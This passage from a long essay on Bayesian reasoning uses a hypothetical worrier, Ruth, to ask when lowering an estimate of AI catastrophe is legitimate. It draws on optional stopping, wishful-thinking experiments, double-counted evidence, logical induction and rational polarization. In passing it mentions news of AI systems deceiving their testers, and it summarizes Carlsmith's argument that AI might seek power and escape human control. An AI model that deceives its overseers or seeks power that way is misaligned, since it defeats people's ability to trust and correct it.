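Ruth might also read balanced sources and stop once she feels better. This looks like cheating, partly because stopping when you like the result is cheating in some kinds of statistics. A scientist who runs a standard significance test after every new observation, and is willing to continue for as long as it takes, will eventually get a positive result even if there is no effect.

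Someone who conditionalizes doesn't have this problem. Suppose three independent reports are available, each as reliable as the first, and Ruth stops reading as soon as her estimate falls below 15%.

| What Ruth reads | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A reassuring report, then stops | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| One alarming report, then two reassuring ones | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Two alarming reports and one reassuring one, starting with an alarming one | 15.8% | 36.4% |
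| Three alarming reports | 6.5% | 66.7% |

The average is 20%. Each of the final estimates is also right given the reports she has read, because her decision to stop depended only on those reports, which she has already taken into account. When she stops at 12.5%, she doesn't need to raise her estimate to correct for having wanted to stop.

Her rule does improve her chance of sleeping. It gives her a 78% chance of ending below 15%, compared with 70% if she always reads all three reports. The difference comes from cases where the first report is reassuring and the next two are alarming. By stopping after the first report, she avoids reading those two, but she also can't get three reassuring reports in a row, which would have taken her below 5%.

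No rule of this kind can make success certain. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, give conditions under which no investigator can design a series of experiments that is sure to leave a hypothesis less probable than it was at the start. They also discuss an onlooker who starts with a different prior but agrees about how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. Ruth's more optimistic friend is in this position if they accept her figures for the report. They then have to admit that she might read an alarming report, however low their own estimate is.

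The result depends on an assumption called countable additivity. Under this assumption, if infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be listed as a first, a second and so on, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, a person can be certain beforehand that their credence will fall. Suppose two whole numbers are each drawn so that every whole number is equally likely. Each number must then have a probability of zero, although some number is certain to come up, so the probabilities don't add up. Before seeing either number, a person might reasonably give a 50% chance that the first is larger. Once they see the first number, whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so their credence that the first is larger drops to zero.

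Ruth can't use this loophole because she will read a finite number of reports with a finite number of possible verdicts. The philosopher Bernhard Salow has described a different apparent exception, in which people can't always tell what evidence they have.

Even with an endless supply of reports, she would have at most an 84% chance of ever reaching 5%. In the remaining futures she would keep reading without ever reaching it, and the more she read, the closer she would come to being certain that a catastrophe was coming.

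People who read until they feel better often also forget much of what alarmed them. They might read two alarming articles and then a soothing one, go to bed, and remember mainly the soothing one in the morning. Ruth may stop reading whenever she likes, but she has to take everything she read into account when she estimates the risk.

### Whether people revise towards comfort

This matters largely because frightened people don't generally weigh evidence correctly. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the best laboratory evidence of this, from five experiments with a total of 1,714 people.

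In the first, 60 volunteers in Amsterdam sat with an electrode on one wrist. On each of 216 trials they saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and reported whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of a painful but mild shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and they could win money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

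Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The researchers also asked how confident they were. Half of the patterns were dangerous, so participants' credences that they had just seen a dangerous one should have averaged 50%, but they averaged 48.57%. This is a direct violation of conservation of expected evidence, because a person could have predicted before the trial that seeing the pattern would, on average, leave them slightly too hopeful. The difference of 1.43 percentage points is small but statistically clear.

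Three further experiments replaced the shock with the threat of losing money. The gaps in accuracy between safe and threatening patterns were about 17, 4 and 8 points. In a fifth experiment, people did the same task for money they might lose or gain. The gap was about 14 points when they stood to lose, but it reversed when they stood to gain, and they leaned slightly towards pessimism. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used gains, which may be why their results were mixed.

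Harder patterns produced more wishful thinking in each of the first four experiments. Raising the prize for accuracy, in one case from 5 pence to £10, made people concentrate harder but did not reduce the bias overall. The exception was a task in which participants judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and could count them. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time, and their wishful thinking nearly disappeared. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that the bias is largely automatic and that only clearer evidence holds it back.

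That is bad news for Ruth, because evidence about AI catastrophe is far more ambiguous than a tilted pattern, and she can't resolve it by counting, as she could with dots. But the effect varied so much between tasks that nobody can use it to predict how far her estimate will drift. Most participants in these experiments showed some wishful thinking, while others reliably erred towards pessimism, and someone who has lain awake for months over a 20% estimate might belong to either group.

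Outside the laboratory, striking evidence comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that ends healthy life at around 50. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. An inexpensive genetic test can show for certain whether they have. Yet Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that fewer than 10% of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Their data covered about 1,000 Americans at risk, according to CNN (2016).

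Chen's model of the anxious patient shows that someone can decline the test without making any mistake. But Oster and colleagues also report, in the version they published in 2013, that untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved differently. Someone with an even chance of having the disease should plan for both possibilities, so avoiding the test can't by itself explain why untested people planned for only one.

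Oster and colleagues explain both findings with a model in which people in effect choose their beliefs, weighing the comfort of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it leads to. In the model, people avoid testing because it would destroy that comfort. This fits the data, but the study was observational and couldn't vary how much people had to fear. Engelmann and colleagues point out that it therefore can't establish that a wish to feel less anxious caused the optimism. The disease itself may also contribute to the optimism, since it can reduce people's awareness of their own symptoms, as *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses.

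Researchers disagree about whether people accept good news about their own future more readily than bad news. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and then asked again. People revised their estimates more when the true figure was better than their own than when it was worse. The researchers concluded that people give bad news too little weight.

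Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that someone reasoning perfectly could produce the same pattern. Suppose a householder thinks that 40% of people will be burgled but, because of good locks, puts their own chance at 25%. They then learn that the true average is 30%. This is good news for the householder, because burglary is rarer than they thought, and they should lower their own estimate to about 18%. But an experimenter who compares 30% with 25% will record it as bad news, and the householder will appear to have refused to accept it.

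Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the asymmetry survived when they corrected for such problems. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including some of the earlier critics, found a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism can't be the cause. The shock experiment avoids most of this dispute because the researchers knew exactly how likely each pattern was and chose at random which one to make frightening. It is therefore better evidence that fear can distort a belief, even though a burglary is closer than a striped pattern to what Ruth worries about.

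### Testing one person's record

Ruth could look for signs of bias in her estimates if she kept a record of them. Augenblick and Rabin turned their result about belief movement into a test for such bias. It checks whether the squared changes in a person's estimates add up to about as much as the fall in their uncertainty. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what the news should have meant.

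The test works best on people who change their minds too much. Ruth's uncertainty at 20% is 0.16, so her movement between now and the end of 2036 should average no more than 0.16. It could be higher by chance, but under a limit derived by Augenblick and Rabin, the probability of a total above 2.18 is less than 5%. Each swing between 20% and 40%, in either direction, adds 0.04, so 55 such swings would be enough to cast serious doubt on her reasoning. The limit is very cautious because it has to hold for any pattern of evidence, however strange.

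A slow slide towards comfort is much harder to detect. If Ruth's estimate fell from 20% to 5% in ten equal steps, her movement would be only 0.00225, while her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.1125. That looks like far too little movement, but *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* includes a proof that no single record can show that someone moved too little. If Ruth believed the danger was spread evenly over ten years, her estimate could properly drift down in tiny steps as each year passed without a catastrophe.

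The test also can't detect biased reading. Someone who never sees certain evidence, or ignores it, still passes if they respond correctly to the rest, because their beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never had that evidence. Ruth could mute every pessimist for a year and still pass.

Augenblick and Rabin mention a variant for beliefs that drift towards a known target, which would suit Ruth better. Her target is 5%. Each time she revises her estimate, she takes how far it was above 5% before the revision and multiplies that by how much it fell, counting a rise as a negative fall. For a Bayesian these products average zero, because the expected revision is always zero. If Ruth's products are positive on average over many revisions, something is pulling her estimates towards the number she wanted.

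The test needs many estimates, but Ruth has only one estimate of catastrophe and may not know the outcome until 2036. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin suggest collecting enough estimates for the total movement to reach at least 3. If Ruth started each question at 20% and followed it until she knew the answer, she would need about 19 questions.

Ruth could look at her estimates in other parts of her life, such as whether a medical result will be bad or whether she will lose her job. There is some reason to think her habits would carry over. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71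 among those who had made an above-average number of forecasts. If Ruth found that her estimates of a dozen private fears had all moved towards whatever comforted her, and that several of those fears had then come true, she would have good reason to distrust a similar shift in her estimate for AI.

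## Correcting an estimate one already doubts

Ruth's 20% may be a careless guess or the result of an arithmetical mistake, rather than what she would believe if she weighed everything she knows. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to a coherent, considered credence, so if her estimate is wrong by standards she already accepts, she can lower it without any news about AI. Someone who wants a lower estimate has no better defence, and it can justify a large reduction.

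It also gives Ruth an answer to the friend who asked whether 5% would be a better estimate than 20%. If she has found a mistake large enough to account for the difference, she can say yes. If the friend then asks why she is still at 20%, she can say that she has already lowered her estimate to 5%.

### How loosely people hold these numbers

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will wipe out humanity, and people's guesses about such odds can depend heavily on the form of the question. When researchers asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median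 answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be a poor guide to what people would believe after careful thought.

Specialists' answers look steadier. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, randomly gave them different versions of a question about the danger. In 2023 the median answer to each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But each researcher saw only one version, so the similar medians don't show that any one researcher would answer all three the same way.

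Some people admit that they did not reach their estimate of AI catastrophe by careful reasoning. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, says an earlier estimate came "mostly through vibes", and then tries to replace it by assigning probabilities to a list of claims about AI. Some of those probabilities are also guesses. Robins gives an 80% chance that the future will go well if people manage to align superintelligent AI, and says this figure comes from vibes too.

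### Three articles about one experiment

Suppose Ruth reconstructs how she reached 20%. A year ago, her odds of catastrophe were 1 to 32, or about 3%. She then read three alarming articles about AI systems deceiving the people who tested them. She thought each article was twice as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if one wasn't, so she doubled her odds three times, to 1 to 16, 1 to 8 and then 1 to 4, which is 20%.

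When she rereads the articles, she notices that all three describe the same experiment. Once it was in the news, other journalists would write about it whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the second and third articles were almost no additional evidence. She should have doubled her odds only once, which gives 1 to 16, or 5.9%.

Nothing has happened in AI since she last read the articles. A year ago she already had all the information she needed but combined it wrongly, so she should move her estimate to 5.9% that afternoon.

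This mistake is harder to notice when the repeated evidence comes from people. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines hearing one person after another announce that they now believe a claim in a highly technical field. Each announcement is a reason to believe the claim slightly more. But if the same piece of evidence persuaded all of them, a listener who can't see that evidence may easily become overconfident. Ruth could make this mistake by counting every worried friend as a separate source.

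She also has to decide how strong the shared evidence is. If she reads the original experiment and concludes that its result is eight times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, her 20% was right by accident. If she thinks it is ten times as probable, her estimate should rise to about 24%. From noticing the repetition, she learns only that she has one piece of evidence instead of three.

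More often, a person only suspects a mistake. Suppose Ruth half remembers that the articles described the same experiment and is 50% sure of it. If they did, her estimate should be 5.9%, and if they didn't, it should be 20%. Her estimate should therefore be the average of the two, about 13%, before she checks the articles. It should fall by 1.4 percentage points for every ten points more confident she is that she made the mistake.

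When she checks, her estimate will either fall to 5.9% or return to 20%. These possible changes from 13% average zero, so her suspicion immediately lowered her estimate by seven points, but she has no reason to expect it to fall further.

### When a revision counts as a correction

Ruth will be relieved to reach 5.9% whether she fixes a real mistake or talks herself into the number. But if the mistake is real, someone who wanted a higher estimate would also have to acknowledge it. A fundraiser who needed an alarming figure might not like hearing that the three articles describe one experiment, but could see that they do. If Ruth objects to 20% only because it feels too gloomy, the fundraiser has nothing to check.

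Ruth's check must also have been able to raise her estimate. Suppose her odds a year ago were 1 to 32 only because she had started at 1 to 8 and halved them after each of two reassuring articles. If those articles also shared a source, she should have halved her odds only once.

| Mistakes Ruth corrects | Odds of catastrophe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Counting the alarming experiment three times | 1 to 16 | 5.9% |
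| Counting the reassuring source twice | 1 to 2 | 33.3% |
| Both | 1 to 8 | 11.1% |

Both mistakes are real, but if Ruth looks only for the kind that raised her estimate, she will stop at 5.9% when the right figure is 11.1%. An equally careful pessimist who looked only for the kind that lowered it would stop at 33.3%.

Real lists of reasons may contain repetition on both sides. *My AI vibes are shifting* counts general geopolitical instability and conflict between the United States and China as two reasons for more risk, and admits that this may be double counting. It also draws two reasons for less risk from the spread of AI revenue among many companies: governments should find it easier to stay in charge of companies when no single one dominates, and spending on enormous data centres becomes harder to justify. These may be separate effects, but anyone checking the list for repetition should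 examine them as closely as the two reasons for more risk.

Finally, if Ruth can foresee a correction, she has to make it now. If she has good grounds for expecting to find enough mistakes by December 2027 to lower her estimate to 5%, those grounds are already a reason to lower it from 20%. The hope of feeling better does not justify a correction.

She can still set a deadline for the review. Finding old articles, tracing their sources and having someone check the arithmetic takes time, and December is a reasonable date to finish. But once she has allowed for the mistakes she suspects, she can't plan for the review to lower her estimate any further.

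### Corrections that raised an estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one argument for AI catastrophe into six steps. The first is that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans. In later steps, some of those systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step, arrived at about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and called the figure "highly-unstable". In a note added in May 2022, 13 months after the report came out, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

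Someone with a considered credence of 5% should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever double. Carlsmith has since acknowledged this and asked whether the evidence of those months was strong enough to explain the change. It may have been, but Carlsmith also thinks the original figure may have been wrong. The problem was visible even without new evidence. The report had put the chance of the relevant AI systems arriving by 2070 at 65%, so an overall estimate of 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did arrive. Carlsmith tried to imagine facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, and didn't expect to feel 92% sure that things would turn out all right.

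Carlsmith recommends that people who come to doubt a very low estimate they have published say "oops" and move to whatever now seems right. He warns against staying close to the old estimate, which they may be tempted to do because a large jump would make their earlier reasoning look bad. The same advice applies to people who were nearly certain of catastrophe and then see reasons for hope.

Carlsmith uses an imagined case to show how little an off-the-cuff number may mean. Someone is asked for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later change it to one in 10⁴⁰. A pedant accuses them of a spectacular failure of Bayesian reasoning, because a person with the first credence should have been almost certain never to reach the second. But the person never had a precise credence in a potato presidency and was just naming very small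 numbers.

So Ruth doesn't have to explain what changed in the world before she abandons a careless 20%. But Carlsmith adds that an earlier self may have known something the present self has forgotten, so Ruth should first try to recall why she said 20%.

Robins's list of claims about AI implied a 37.5% chance of doom, which seemed far too high. He cut it more than tenfold because past prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. His 2026 sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the resulting estimate as 3.38%, although the earlier post has 2.76% in its title. In the sequel, he rejects the method behind the cut as "completely wrong" and keeps only one of the three reasons, the superforecasters' estimates, with a weight of 60%.

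The overall estimate in the sequel is 17.42%, up from 3.38%. Little of the rise comes from the year's events, which raised the estimate based on the list of claims only from 37.5% to 42.2%. With the old discount still in place, the overall estimate would have risen to about 4.1%. The rest of the increase came from removing most of that discount, which had once looked like a sensible correction.

### Different reasons on different days

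Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has said that he might give a probability of 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered new evidence in between. He asks readers to treat his published percentages as having half a significant figure. Carlsmith reports similar swings. On some days he finds it hard to see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems to depend on too many specific things happening.

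Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested to Carlsmith, as an explanation, that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different considerations may stand out on different days. The estimate someone gives on a particular day would then reflect only what they happened to remember that day.

Suppose Ruth starts from odds of 1 to 4 and has four further considerations. Two are alarming and should each double her odds, and two are reassuring and should each halve them. They cancel out, so her estimate should stay at 20%. But she says 50% on a bad day, when she remembers only the alarming pair, and 5.9% on a good day, when she remembers only the reassuring pair.

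Ruth moves between the two numbers because she keeps forgetting half of what she knows, not because she learns anything new. Carlsmith wonders whether the Bayesian limits should apply to the average of such estimates over time rather than to each daily number. In this example, if good and bad days are equally common, the average stays at about 28%, which is still higher than the 20% that all four considerations support. Ruth would do better to write down all four and weigh them together.

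The swings also make it easy to mistake a good mood for a successful plan. If Ruth asks herself for a number on a good day in December 2027, she may honestly answer 5.9% and conclude that her estimate has fallen, even though she would say 50% on a bad day that week.

### What a therapist can expect

Another person may notice Ruth's mistake before she does. Suppose she tells her therapist about the three alarming articles, and the therapist has read them and knows that they all describe the same experiment. The therapist expects Ruth's estimate to fall to about 6% once she compares the articles. Ruth doesn't suspect a mistake, so she still expects her future estimate to be 20% on average.

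Neither of them is breaking the rule, because it doesn't require the therapist's forecast of Ruth's estimate to match Ruth's own. Ruth's optimistic friend also expected her estimate to fall, but only because the friend disagreed with her about AI. The therapist, by contrast, could put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, for reasons that have never come up in a session, and still expect Ruth to lower her estimate when she finds her mistake.

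Their forecasts should start to converge as soon as the therapist speaks. If the therapist says that Ruth seems to have counted one experiment three times, and Ruth thinks there is an even chance that this is right, her estimate should drop to 13% before she checks at home.

A therapist may instead rely on experience with other clients. Suppose seven in ten clients who arrive with an estimate of 20% or more have a lower one six months later. The therapist can reasonably predict that Ruth's estimate will probably fall too, but can't tell from this record whether the later estimates are more accurate. Some clients may have found mistakes they made while panicking, and others may have stopped reading the news. If Ruth hears about the record, she should lower her estimate now only to the extent that she thinks those clients were correcting mistakes she might share. The therapist can still expect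 her estimate to fall further, but Ruth shouldn't treat that expected fall as a forecast about AI.

### People who have not finished thinking

Some mistakes take much longer to find than a repeated source. Ruth may have all the facts she needs and still not have worked out what they imply about AI, so a year of thinking could change her estimate even if she learned no new facts. This seems to make a planned fall in her estimate easier to justify, because the usual proof of conservation of expected evidence is about learning evidence.

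*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a person who knows a computer's program but is unsure what it will output. The output may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they haven't calculated. They have to look at the coin to find out how it landed, but they can work out the digit just by thinking.

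Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. If one statement implies another, a coherent person can't be less confident of the second than of the first. If the digit is a 7, that follows from mathematics alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, a standard no real person meets.

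Garrabrant and colleagues replace this standard with one that a computer program can meet. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Traders can buy and sell at these prices every day, and the reasoner revises them as it thinks. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

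A version of conservation of expected evidence still holds for such a reasoner. If φ is a statement, then in the long run

P_now(φ) ≈ E_now[P_later(φ)],

where E_now is the reasoner's present expectation. Today's credence comes ever closer to the average credence the reasoner expects to have after more thought. Roughly speaking, if its prices kept rising in a way that a trader could predict, the trader could buy early, sell later and go on doing so for ever.

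A diner who guesses that a restaurant bill comes to £180, but knows that totals are usually 10% above their guesses, should raise the guess to £198 before adding up the bill. The total may still surprise them, but they should no longer expect to have guessed too low. Similarly, if Ruth has noticed that her estimates of frightening things usually fall by a third once she works through them, she should take that into account before she begins.

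A reasoner's current credence can equal its expected later credence even when its later thinking is untrustworthy. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner that has a 50% credence in a statement and expects to work out whether it is true and then believe the opposite. Its credence will go to 0% if the statement is true and to 100% if it is false. Its expected later credence is therefore 50%, as the rule requires, but the reasoner would be foolish to trust what it will later believe.

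Logical inductors also have a property that rules out this case. In the long run, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above some level, its present credence in the statement under that supposition is at least about that high. This resembles the Reflection principle, with an exception for statements that refer to the reasoner's own future credences. For example, "you will give this statement a probability below 50%" becomes false if the reasoner later gives it 50% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the reasoner use its future credences only with limited precision.

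These results are only a loose guide for Ruth. They concern purely logical questions, whereas hers also depends on facts about the world that nobody can work out by thinking. They also describe what happens eventually over an endless series of statements, with no useful guarantee about how soon, and Ruth has one question and a year to think about it. A logical inductor's credences could drift in a predictable direction for its first thousand days without violating the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If more thought lowers Ruth's estimate, the theorem doesn't show that she was irrational to start higher. But once she can predict the fall, she has the same reason as the diner to act on it now.

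### Calling any comforting change a correction

A determined person can describe almost any drop in their estimate as correcting a mistake. Ruth could say that she slept badly when she chose 20%, that her friends are unusually gloomy and that newspapers exaggerate. All of this might be true, but she might also find such faults more easily when correcting them would bring relief, since people tend to favour the less frightening reading of ambiguous evidence.

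She can guard against this partly by asking how large a correction each fault supports. She can correct for the repeated experiment, lowering her estimate from 20% to 5.9%, because she knows how many times she doubled her odds. A bad night's sleep is a reason to make the estimate again once she is rested, but it doesn't tell her how much to change it, and the new estimate could turn out higher.

Even an exact calculation can depend heavily on a choice of method. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and 40% to the writer's own estimate of 42.2%. The writer calls the weight largely arbitrary and says he or she could also have averaged on a logarithmic scale. That method averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the percentages, so very low estimates pull the result down much further. With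 the same estimates and weights, it gives 4.9%.

Both methods have serious defenders, so if Ruth were in the writer's position and wanted to reach 5%, she could choose the logarithmic one, apply it correctly and call the result a technical improvement. To make this harder, she could choose a method before working out what it gives, and use the same method for questions where she has no preferred answer. She could also give the figures to someone who doesn't know what they refer to or which result she wants.

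It also matters when she stops looking for mistakes. Suppose she finds that she counted the alarming experiment three times, feels better at 5.9%, and decides not to examine the two reassuring articles. She can skip that check, but her estimate should allow for what she might have found. If she thinks there is an even chance that those articles also shared a source, her estimate should be halfway between 5.9% and 11.1%, or 8.5%.

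These precautions can't guarantee that Ruth is being honest with herself. But refusing every comforting correction would also be a bias. If she kept her estimate at 20% after seeing that three articles described one experiment, just because she didn't trust her own relief, she would be keeping a mistake she knew about. And if she finds no other mistakes, she should stop at 5.9%, even though she was hoping for 5%.

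## Disputed exceptions to the rule

Suppose Ruth has checked her reasoning and found no mistakes, so 20% is now her considered estimate. Some philosophers would still allow her to expect a lower estimate next year, because they deny that a rational person's expected change of mind is always zero. If they are right, Ruth might foresee the drop without having to lower her estimate today and without planning to reason badly.

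### Evidence that is hard to interpret

People often can't tell how far a piece of evidence should move them. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) calls such evidence ambiguous and argues that it can make a rational person's beliefs drift in a direction they could have predicted.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. An imaginary player called Haley sees letters with gaps between them, such as P-A-ET (for "planet"), and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. A fair coin determines whether she gets a puzzle that has a solution, so she starts with 50% credence that a word fits. If one does, she has an even chance of finding it in time.

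If Haley finds a word, she should be certain that the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, the usual calculation gives heads a probability of one third, because a quarter of all games contain a word she misses and half contain no word. Dorst thinks this calculation leaves out hints. A string of letters can look like a word, and a player who misses the word may pick up hints of it without being sure that they are hints. In Dorst's model, the rational credence after a failed search is two thirds if there is a word and one third if there isn't, but Haley can't tell which credence is rational for her.

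| | Probability | Credence in a word, usual calculation | Credence in a word, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and Haley finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and Haley misses it | 25% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average | | 50% | 58.3% |

Haley can expect the rational credence in heads to rise to about 58%, even though she knows the coin is fair. She also has a good reason to follow the last column, since it is at least as accurate as the column before it in every row.

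Dorst generalises this with two theorems about changes of belief that a person *values*, meaning that they expect the change to leave them at least as accurate, and at least as good at making decisions, on every subject. If rational people are always certain which credences are rational for them, they value exactly the changes that conserve expected evidence. If they can reasonably doubt which credences are rational for them, they can value a change that doesn't conserve it.

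To test whether people drift in this way, Dorst gave participants four puzzles, each with its own coin. For half of the participants, a word fitted the puzzle if the coin landed heads, and for the other half, if it landed tails. By the end, the first group's average credence in heads was 57.7% and the second group's was 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, and it was clear what each colour meant. A black marble settled how the coin had landed, while a red one was weak evidence the other way. The average credences of the two marble groups diverged much less.

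The experiment shows that an observer can predict the drift, but not that the drift is rational. A player who stayed at 50% after every failed search would average 62.5%, which is also a drift towards heads. Dorst included the urns to test whether people were just reacting too little to weak evidence, and the smaller gap there counts against that explanation. But players may still find a failed search harder to weigh properly than a red marble.

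### Searching for a flaw in the argument

Dorst says looking for a flaw in an argument is also a search of this kind, so Ruth could try to use the exception. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the best argument for catastrophe has a serious flaw. Her estimate would be 10% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. She spends a weekend looking for a flaw, with the same chance of success as Haley.

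In Dorst's model, Ruth's estimate should go to 10% if she finds a flaw, to 16.7% if she misses one, and to 23.3% if the argument is sound. The average is 18.3%. She could therefore expect a fall of 1.7 points and still be right to stay at 20% until she has looked for a flaw.

This would be a real but small exception to the argument against planned reassurance. If she also spent a weekend looking for flaws in an equally important argument for safety, she should expect her estimate of catastrophe to rise by the same amount. And if the argument for catastrophe is sound, searching it for flaws should leave her more worried.

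The exception is also easy to abuse. After a failed search, 16.7% is the right estimate only if Ruth missed a flaw in the argument. If she adopts it after every failed search, telling herself that something must be wrong with the argument, her expected estimate is 15%, and Dorst's model doesn't support the extra fall. She would find this mistake hard to notice, since in the model she can't tell whether she missed a flaw or there was none to find.

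Many searches in a row could produce a large change. Dorst proves that Haley can start out 50% confident that more than half of a long series of coins will land heads, and correctly predict that she will end up almost certain of it. After each search, she forgets the letters but keeps the opinion she formed about the coin. Before each search, she expects it to make her more accurate about the coins. But at the outset she expects the whole series of searches to make her *less* accurate, because it will leave her almost certain of something she now thinks is only 50% likely.

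Ruth would have the same problem if she planned to lower her estimate to 5% through a series of searches. Dorst notes that the usual limit on large changes still applies to any series of changes that a person values, so Ruth could value this series only if she gave it at most an 84% chance of getting her to 5%. If she gives it a higher chance, she already expects the series as a whole to mislead her, even if each search seems sensible at the time.

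### Whether the evidence is really ambiguous

Dorst also argues that politics provides everyday violations of the rule. In the post *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a newcomer to politics named Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is also 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who become political either accept both claims or reject both. If he thinks he has at least a 40% chance of joining each side, and would then be at least 70% sure that his side was right about both claims, he should expect his confidence that they are both true or both false to rise to at least 56%.

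Perhaps Nathan shouldn't treat the claims as unrelated, since a party that is right about abortion may be more likely to be right about guns. Dorst replies with a more general proof that works without that assumption. It assumes only that Nathan expects his later opinions on the two claims to be positively correlated, and that he doesn't expect to see less connection between the claims than he does now. A reader objected that Nathan's credence might change when he learns what the parties believe, which would be ordinary evidence. Dorst answered that anyone about to form political opinions already knows what they believe.

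Nathan's case is good evidence that people's opinions drift predictably, but it doesn't show that they should. He may just be absorbing the views of the people around him, as Ruth might in a job among optimists. In a follow-up post, *Ideological Bayesians*, Dorst suggests that limited attention can have a similar effect. When a speaker is both insightful and aggressive, fans tend to notice the insight, while critics tend to notice the aggression. A frightened reader might notice only the comforting half of a mixed report, and would need to correct for that selective reading.

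*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule. It argues that the ambiguity disappears once we specify what Haley observes. She observes whether the letters *seem* word-like to her, not whether they *are*, and she can have credences in advance about how they will seem. Suppose they seem word-like in two thirds of the games where she misses a word and in one third of the games with no word. After a failed search, her credence in a word should then be 50% if they seem word-like and 20% if they don't. She has a 33.3% chance of the first result, a 41.7% chance of the second and a 25% chance of finding a word, so her average credence is still 50%.

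Dorst would reply that Haley may not be sure how the letters seem to her either. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is always something she can be certain she has noticed. The post's argument is persuasive as advice, because a player who keeps a record of her hunches can learn how reliable they are. It is less persuasive as a proof that such doubt could never be rational. The post concedes that real people can't keep track of credences about everything they might observe, so their estimates will often drift predictably, but it treats this drift as a failure of rationality.

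A commenter on the post tries to show that Haley would be certain to lose money. Suppose she expects her credence in heads to rise to 52%. The commenter buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The commenter also pays her 48 cents for the right to receive, after her search, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. One ticket must pay, so the commenter spends 98 cents and gets $1 back.

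But Haley still thinks tails is 50% likely, so she has no reason to sell that right for 48 cents. Suppose the commenter instead waits and buys the second ticket at whatever price Haley then considers fair. In Dorst's model, she gains about 17 cents if there is no word, loses about 17 if she misses one and loses 50 if she finds one. She isn't certain to lose, but by her initial credences she loses about eight cents on average, so she shouldn't agree in advance to trade at whatever price she will later consider fair.

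### Evidence one can't recognise

A white wall under red light looks like a red wall. Some philosophers, called externalists, think that someone looking at a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone looking at the white wall has evidence only of how it looks. The second person can't tell that they lack conclusive evidence.

If this is right, people can arrange to get evidence for what they want to believe. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines someone who wants to think their colleagues like them, whether or not it's true. This person asks a friend who knows the answer to paint a white wall red if the colleagues like them, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. Looking at the wall may then give them conclusive evidence that they are popular, but it can't give them any evidence that they aren't.

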